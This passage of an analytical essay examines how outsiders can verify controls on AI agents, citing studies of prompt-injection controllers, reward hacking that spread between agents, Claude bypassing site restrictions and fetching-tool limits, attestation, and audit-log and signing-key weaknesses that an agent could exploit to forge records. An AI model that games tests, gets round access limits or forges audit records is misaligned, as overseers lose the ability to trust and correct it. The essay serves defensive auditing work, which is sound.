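|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a clear result | 71 | 69 | 69 |
| Cases where the model attempted the attacker's goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes outside the grants that took effect | 57 of 57 | 0 of 98 | 0 of 93 |
| Tasks completed without hostile text | 68 of 69 | 60 of 68 | 59 of 67 |

The three arrangements would look equally secure if we counted only successful attacks, although one of them had no control. The third row shows that the system carried out every write outside the grants when it had no controller, while both controllers refused every such write. Agents may have attempted more of these writes under the controllers because they retried after a refusal.

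Liu puts a 95% upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of attempts, but this bound applies only to these tasks and this way of writing hostile text, so the result doesn't show that the models always resist attack. It also doesn't show that the controllers stop attacks, because there were none to stop.

Better evidence about the controllers comes from elsewhere in Liu's paper. In an earlier experiment, a DeepSeek model achieved the attacker's goal in four runs without a controller. In runs with a controller, it made ten calls towards such goals, and the two controllers blocked all ten. In another test, a script attempted 18 violations, and both controllers stopped every one. When Liu removed the code in HCP that matches calls to grants, six of the 18 succeeded. This shows that the matching code had stopped those six, which no number of runs with a well-behaved model could have shown.

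In the DeepSeek runs, no attacker achieved its goal under the controllers. Someone who examined only the final results would have concluded that the model was behaving well, but the log of refusals showed otherwise. A company that replaces one model with another should compare the two models' refused attempts as well as their completed actions.

On tasks without hostile text, the controllers reduced completion from 98.6% to about 88%. Whether that drop was acceptable depends on what counts as an unauthorised write, and Liu's definition is strict. The grants allowed all reads, but only the writes in AgentDojo's reference solution to the task. In the earlier experiment, the controllers blocked 40 calls unrelated to an attack. Fifteen of these differed from the reference in a date or time, and eight in a title.

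Liu later re-examined all 241 writes that the controllers had refused in the two experiments. Of these, 219 differed in substance from every reference action with the same tool, 15 used a tool that the reference solution didn't use, six were unclear, and one was equivalent. More lenient rules about formats and capital letters would not have admitted any of them, so trivial differences in spelling don't explain most refusals. But a user might be happy with a different meeting time, and Liu accepts that the classification doesn't establish what users wanted. Without a controller, 13 of the 57 ungranted writes occurred in runs with no hostile text, where agents completed nearly every task, so at least some of those 13 were probably acceptable ways to do the work.

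A real company would have a harder time than Liu did, because it has no reference solution to base its grants on. It would have to guess in advance which changes each task needs, and it would let through more unwanted writes or block more legitimate work depending on how generous its guesses were.

### How cheating spread between agents

Liu's agents each worked alone, whereas Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that could see each other's work. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to alter the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain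 if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Some of the difference between lone agents and teams therefore comes from how the task was described, not from the presence of other agents.

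Other agents' work had a larger effect. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in the record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, and copying fell from 96% to 68%. Because only that line changed, this is good evidence that the label itself influenced the agents. But the record also gave them a working method, which may explain why 68% still copied the cheat after the reversal.

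Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence that cheating neighbours caused the cheating, because Vaid planted only one cheater in each network and didn't choose which agents would later have cheating neighbours. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating doesn't always spread.

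Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and behaviour varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid supplied the first cheat in most experiments, so the figures don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work.

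For an auditor, the important point is that nearly all of this happened through permitted actions. Agents read files, wrote code, ran tests and submitted their work, as they were supposed to do. Existing kinds of control would have observed different parts of it:

| Control | What it could have observed | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| File permissions or a sandbox | An attempt to change the test file | Code written to give the answer a test expects |
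| Kernel monitor | Which files each agent read and wrote | Whether the code was honest |
| Reviewer that reads the code | The cheat itself | Its influence on agents who read it later |
| Log of which agent read whose work | The route by which cheating spread | Whether the work was a cheat, unless someone had labelled it |

Vaid tested the third of these controls. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheating submissions. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated as well. The reviewer kept cheats from being accepted, almost exactly as its documentation would have described, but cheating still spread to other agents. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the shared record would stop the spread. This control would at least act on an effect that software can detect.

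A proof-carrying contract could make matters worse if its goal were badly chosen. For example, it might release payment when a programmer's agent proves that the visible tests have passed. An agent that cheated could prove this truthfully and be paid without further approval from the client, while an honest agent could never collect.

### Restrictions that belong to somebody else

Controls inside a company's own system can also miss harm to other people's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour by Claude. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind an access restriction, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic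 says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the incidents it disclosed in July and September.

The report doesn't give rates for how often Claude does these things. It also doesn't specify exactly which controls were active, because Anthropic deliberately left out details that could expose the affected systems. But the four descriptions are enough to work out what different kinds of control could have observed in principle.

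A list of permitted hosts can block a website entirely, but it can't distinguish reading a page on a permitted site from submitting a form there. An approval gate on form submissions could have stopped the sensitive submission if the person reviewing it understood what it would do. The commands ran on someone else's server, so a kernel monitor on Anthropic's machine would have recorded an outgoing connection but not what happened on the server, which the server's owner would be better placed to find out.

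The data behind an access restriction is the hardest case. The website owner set the restriction, and the agent's system probably had no matching rule, so an auditor could find every documented control working and no record of a violation. The limits in the fetching tool, however, were part of Anthropic's system. A log of the requests the tool approved might have looked normal, but an independent record of where its connections led could have revealed the problem.

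According to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. If the evaluations have no other connection to the web, this prevents all four kinds of behaviour from affecting real websites during those evaluations, whatever the model tries. It doesn't make the model less likely to try, and the evaluations can no longer show how the model behaves on the real web.

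Anthropic has also built a control that depends on a judgement about behaviour. A classifier checks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. According to the company, when the classifier flags either one, the control blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The control stops only the behaviour that the classifier recognises.

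None of this is evidence of agents acting together. In its September assessment of the more serious incidents, Anthropic found that each involved a single instance of Claude, which stayed within its assigned exercise and never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. Vaid's agents did influence one another, but in a laboratory task. It is unclear how often the two problems occur together in deployed systems.

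### When listing the forbidden effects is enough

Defenders of envelope claims have a good reply to much of this, which is that a control can limit behaviour nobody predicted. A bank can stop customers from withdrawing more than they have without predicting what they want. Likewise, the example company doesn't need to know why its operations agent drafts an email, as long as no email leaves without approval. If a bad habit spread through a hundred agents, a sound gate would still hold every email. The company would notice the habit only as a longer queue of approval requests, which might make the approver less careful.

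This reply is convincing where people can list the forbidden effects, a trusted component observes all of them, and the effects are unacceptable whatever the reason. Spending over a limit and writing outside a folder meet these conditions. Controls A and C, and the part of control B that makes an email wait, can therefore rely on the envelope alone. Predictions about the model would add little to a sound proof of these.

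The reply is much weaker when an action can be right or wrong depending on the circumstances. Submitting a form, passing a test and ordering 40 parts are ordinary work. A company can forbid such an action and lose the work, or permit it and rely on evidence about how the agent behaves. That evidence has to come from tests in realistic conditions, which for a team of agents means letting them see each other's work. An agent that Vaid had tested only on its own would have seemed far more reliable than it was in a team.

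Sometimes the company can change the task so that software can check for more of the effects it cares about. For example, Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. An ordinary program can enforce that condition, whereas no permission system can apply a rule about how an agent works, such as "Don't write code for particular test inputs." The condition protects the company only against the mistakes that the hidden tests detect.

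## Can an outsider confirm the controls, and for how long?

Most of the tests described so far require access to read the code, change the settings and run the agents. Customers, insurers and regulators rarely have that much access. They usually depend on what the company shows them on a particular day, and the system may be different a month later.

### What an assessor can inspect

A control can work even if nobody outside the company has good reason to believe that it does. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST SP 800-53, 2020), the US government's catalogue of security controls, distinguishes a control's strength, which it calls functionality, from the confidence people can have in the control, which it calls assurance.

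According to NIST, the procedures in the companion guide SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, verify that controls are implemented, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired results. The guide lists four things to assess: specifications (documents such as policies and architectural designs), mechanisms (the hardware and software), activities that people carry out, and the people themselves. Its three methods are examining material, interviewing people, and testing a mechanism or activity by running it and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

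For the example company's control B, under which a person approves every email, the evidence might look like this:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture document | The company intends to have an approval gate | Whether any code implements it |
| Source code | A gate exists, and certain routes lead to it | Whether the company runs this code |
| Effective configuration | The gate was on when the assessor read the settings | Whether it was on the day before |
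| Test results | The gate held the emails in the test | Routes that nobody tried |
| Live records | The recorded emails had approvals | Emails missing from the records |
| Interviews with approvers | How staff describe their decisions | Whether they work that way when busy |

Who produced the evidence matters as much as what kind of evidence it is. A company can choose which test results to share, so an assessor learns more by choosing the tests. Tests that replay fixed actions without a model, as guardscope's do, work well for this because an outsider can repeat them and expect the same result.

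Asking the agent about its own controls does not count as an interview, because the model's answer depends on its prompt and training and may describe a gate that a developer has since removed.

### A good design and a record of operation

Financial auditors distinguish between a control that is well designed and one that worked throughout a period. American accountants therefore write two types of reports about service companies. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

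Reading the code and trying a few forbidden actions would support a Type 1 conclusion about control B. A Type 2 conclusion needs records from the whole period. The auditor has to start with the emails that were sent and look for an approval for each one, because starting with the approvals would never reveal an unapproved email. The list of sent emails should come from the mail service and not from the harness's own log, though the mail service's list still leaves out email sent through any other service.

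Auditors usually check a sample of paper records. An agent's records are digital, so a program can compare every email with its approval, which eliminates sampling error. Confirming the controls for the whole period is harder, because a company may have installed a dozen versions of its harness in that time. A test of the last version does not cover the other eleven, so the auditor also needs a dated history of changes to the code and settings.

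### NIST's unfinished guidance for agents

Assessors could eventually use control overlays to decide which evidence to request. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance derived by tailoring a standard baseline. In NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, tailoring includes choosing controls from SP 800-53, modifying them for particular risks, and filling in values the catalogue leaves blank. Two of the five proposed overlays are for agents, one for a single agent and one for several working together.

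Neither has reached a public draft. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both as proposed use cases when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. (The new title follows an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for AI.) The most advanced document on the page is an annotated outline from January about predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications. NIST therefore asks for no agent-specific evidence yet. Assessors can still apply the general catalogue, but they have to decide for themselves what its controls require of agents, such as what an information-flow control requires when one agent passes notes to another.

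NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives more specific advice to organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Its ten voluntary practices include testing controls before deployment, checking that monitors work, keeping evidence, and verifying containment again before agents resume work after an incident. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and recommend working with independent external auditors.

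That document's definition of "control incident" could mislead an auditor. It means a significant action that compromises the operator's controls and that nobody instructed, but the agencies count an attacker's hidden instructions as instructions. If hidden instructions on a web page made the operations agent send an unapproved email, the company might record a security incident but no control incident. An auditor of control B would therefore need the records of both kinds of incident.

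Bank examiners have legal powers of inspection, which makes a voluntary arrangement look weak by comparison. The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, has issued a framework for examining how banks use AI and agents. The framework has separate parts on testing, on documentation and auditability, and on internal audit and independent challenge.

### How remote attestation works

An assessor who has read the source code still doesn't know whether the company runs it. Remote attestation can close this particular gap. It relies on a security chip, or a protected part of the processor, that holds a signing key nobody can extract. For an approval gate, the procedure would be:

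1. The auditor reviews the gate's source code, builds the program from it, and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes.
2. When the company's machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the result to a register in the chip.
3. The auditor sends the machine a new random number.
4. The chip signs the register's value together with that number.
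5. The auditor checks the signature using the manufacturer's certificate, checks the random number, and compares the register with the value that the audited software should produce.

The random number prevents the company from replaying an old answer. The register needs protection too, because a malicious program could otherwise erase the record of its own start. Software can therefore only extend the register, not set it. If R is the register's value, x the next piece of software and H the hash function, the update is

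R ← H(R ‖ H(x)),

where ‖ means joining two values end to end. The final value depends on every piece and on the order in which they loaded. No program can work out what to add to bring R back to the expected value.

The comparison also requires reproducible builds. If building the same source code twice gives slightly different programs, an outsider can't match the fingerprint to the code the auditor read.

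A match shows that a machine with a genuine chip loaded the audited software, but not that the software is correct. Attestation of Claude Code's old, faulty list of exempt commands would have confirmed only that the list had loaded exactly as published. A match also does not show that every action reaches the gate. The operations agent's shell could still send email by another route while the gate passed each attestation.

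Other gaps depend on what the machine measures. If it hashes the gate's program but not its settings file, the company could load the audited gate with approvals turned off. Hashing at startup also misses changes that an attacker later makes to the program in memory. And the company might attest one machine while its agents run on another.

A separate service could partly close the last gap by holding the mail service's password and releasing it only to a machine that has just passed attestation. Email from that account would then have to come from a machine running the audited gate, provided that nobody kept another copy of the password. This is stronger than a fingerprint alone because it ties the ability to send email to the audited code. It works even if the agent's model runs on another company's servers, because the gate has to hold the email whatever the model proposes.

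### How evidence expires

A test result describes the versions that someone tested. Suppose each update to the harness has a probability q of breaking a control, independently of the others. After n updates, the chance that the control is still intact is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

With weekly updates and q = 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that an accurate certificate is still accurate after a year is 0.99⁵², or about 59%.

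Not every change affects the same evidence, so a company doesn't have to repeat everything each time.

| What changed | Evidence that lapses | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How often agents attempt forbidden actions, and how well a reviewing model judges them | Tests of behaviour, and a comparison of refused attempts |
| Harness or framework | Timing of approvals and stops, and coverage | Tests that replay actions without a model |
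| Tool or MCP server | Which tools can cause an effect, and what their code does | The comparison of descriptions with code, and the search for unguarded routes |
| Skill or instruction file | How often agents follow advisory rules | A review of the changed text |
| Permissions or settings | The effective configuration | One forbidden and one permitted attempt for each restriction |

A sound proof about every possible agent survives a change of model, which is a practical advantage of such proofs.

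Pinning components keeps a confirmation valid for longer. A company pins a component by recording its exact version or hash and refusing anything else until someone approves an update. This works for files on the company's own machines. For a tool server that another company runs, a pin fixes the address but not the code behind it, and the provider of a hosted model may alter the service without changing any files on the customer's machines. Pinning also preserves faults, so a company that had pinned an old version of Claude Code would have kept the flaw in that version's network proxy.

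Scheduled tests limit how long a broken control can go unnoticed. With a test every 30 days, a control that breaks at a random moment stays broken for an average of 15 days before a test finds it. If the example company sent 200 emails a day, about 3,000 could go out in that time without passing through the gate. Running the tests after every known change shortens this period, and the scheduled tests catch failures caused by changes that nobody announced.

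### Testing a system with its own violations

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes Rel(AI)Build, a system that applies several of these ideas to agent definitions, the files that give a coding agent its prompt, tools and permissions. The system stores a hash of each approved definition. When someone installs a definition, it recomputes the hash and stops the installation if the hashes differ. It also rejects definitions that list tools above their permission level, and it screens shell commands against a list of forbidden patterns.

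Madatha tested it in June 2026 on 237 definitions from the project's own registry. All 237 converted without errors into the formats of seven coding products. Madatha then introduced 45 violations:

| Violation | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Definition altered after the system recorded its hash | 10 | 10 |
| Definition given a tool above its permission level | 15 | 15 |
| Command or file path written to match a forbidden pattern | 20 | 20 |

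As Madatha says, the perfect score means little, because the tests show only that the detectors match inputs built for them to detect, not how well they work in the field. A hash check that catches one altered file will catch ten, so the first row amounts to roughly one test. The 237 clean definitions show that the system doesn't reject acceptable files from its own registry, but they don't test detection. The tests are still worth repeating after each update, because a missed violation would show that something had broken.

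A company's tests of its controls would be better evidence if someone other than the developers had written the test violations and kept them secret from the developers, as the high failure rates in ShellSieve's tests suggest. A company can also disable a check and confirm that its tests then fail, as Liu did with HCP.

Madatha lists four of the seven products, including Codex, as doing little or nothing to enforce the permissions in an agent definition while the agent runs. A converted file for one of these products can therefore declare the right permissions and pass every test at installation, but the harness may still not apply them. Codex's sandbox is a separate mechanism and needs its own tests.

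Rel(AI)Build measures drift, meaning gradual change away from an approved version, by comparing words. If A is the set of different words in the approved text and B the set in the current text, their Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The system treats a value of 0.80 or more as low risk and a value below 0.60 as high risk, which requires human review. Madatha acknowledges that nobody has calibrated these thresholds against changes in agents' behaviour.

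The measure is poorly suited to controls. Adding k new words to a text with n different words gives J = n/(n + k), so adding one new word to a text with 100 different words leaves J at 0.99. It would take 67 new words to reach the high-risk zone. Madatha puts this at roughly 40% of the original length, but the formula gives two thirds. Some reversals don't change J at all. If "operations" and "research" are swapped in the sentence "The operations agent may send email, but the research agent may not", Control A permits what it used to forbid, but J is still 1 because the set of words is the same.

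An ordinary hash would detect the swap immediately, but it would also change if someone corrected a comma. It makes sense to review every change in the hash and use the similarity score, at most, to decide which reviews come first.

An agent may also be able to forge the records an outsider would check. By default, Rel(AI)Build stamps its list of installed definitions with a key that any program running under the same user account can read. Coding agents often run shell commands under that account, so unless a sandbox blocks access, an agent could alter the list and stamp it again. Madatha says the stamp protects against accidental corruption, not against an attacker, and suggests an organisational signing key for stronger protection.

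The audit log has a similar weakness. The paper calls it hash-chained, but in the check it describes, each line's hash covers only that line. Someone could delete a line, and every remaining line would still pass. In a true chain, each hash also covers the one before it, so deleting a line makes all the later ones fail. Even then, the company could rewrite the entire log without detection unless an outsider had kept a copy of a recent hash.

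Madatha's survey of public code projects suggests that few teams manage agent configuration files closely. Of 6,145 such files, 58% had never changed since they were added. This is partly because many were only a few months old, but the agent files also changed less often per month than the projects' automation scripts. The paper's headline figure, that 10.1% of files are exact copies of files in unrelated projects, is less informative about agents because about four fifths of the 30,581 files it covers are automation scripts.

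A control may have changed even if its file has not, because the model, the harness and the tools around it may all have changed.

### What METR learned from withheld material

Everything above assumes that the company gives the assessor access. A review by METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, illustrates how much access can matter. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Part of the argument rests on controls. An appendix covers monitoring that examines activity afterwards and interventions, such as sandboxes and classifiers, that block it.

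METR's reviewers could read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version alone would have overestimated the monitoring and could not have discovered the mistake.

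Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. In NIST's terms, they examined a specification, Anthropic's account of its monitoring, and didn't test the mechanism itself. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say its feedback didn't change their conclusions. The publication of such a critical review suggests that Anthropic didn't use its veto to avoid embarrassment in this case. But outsiders can infer very little from the absence of a critical review when the company holds a veto.

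The next review had better terms. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic supplied the private report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This right lets readers judge how much of the argument is missing without requiring the company to reveal secrets.

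Both reviews concern models as they stood on 15 July. The first appeared 97 days later and the second 113 days later. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier assessment of four companies, gives its assessment period at the top as 16 February to 16 March. Stating the dates lets readers work out what may have changed since, though it does not make old evidence current.

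### The White House's dates for auditors

Six companies have promised to hire external auditors. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced dates for commitments that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had made under a September accord. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor, and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

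The commitments are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The passages quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also do not specify what the auditors must test, how much access they will get, who qualifies as independent, or whether the results will be published.

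The purpose of the controls is vague too. They are meant to "monitor the alignment of models" in critical areas, so that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". The first phrase is about how models behave and the second is about what they can reach, which take different evidence to verify. An auditor could test a list of permitted hosts in an afternoon, but no comparable test exists for a model's alignment.

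Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the discussion of auditing is ahead of the science because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. This is a fair description of claims about losing control of AI, but it applies much less to documented controls. For example, an outsider can test the claim "Shell commands write only inside the project folder, in this version, with these settings", and a single file written outside the folder would refute it.

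The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have no agreed standard to audit against. They could help write it, but they would then be checking the companies against rules they had drafted for paying clients.
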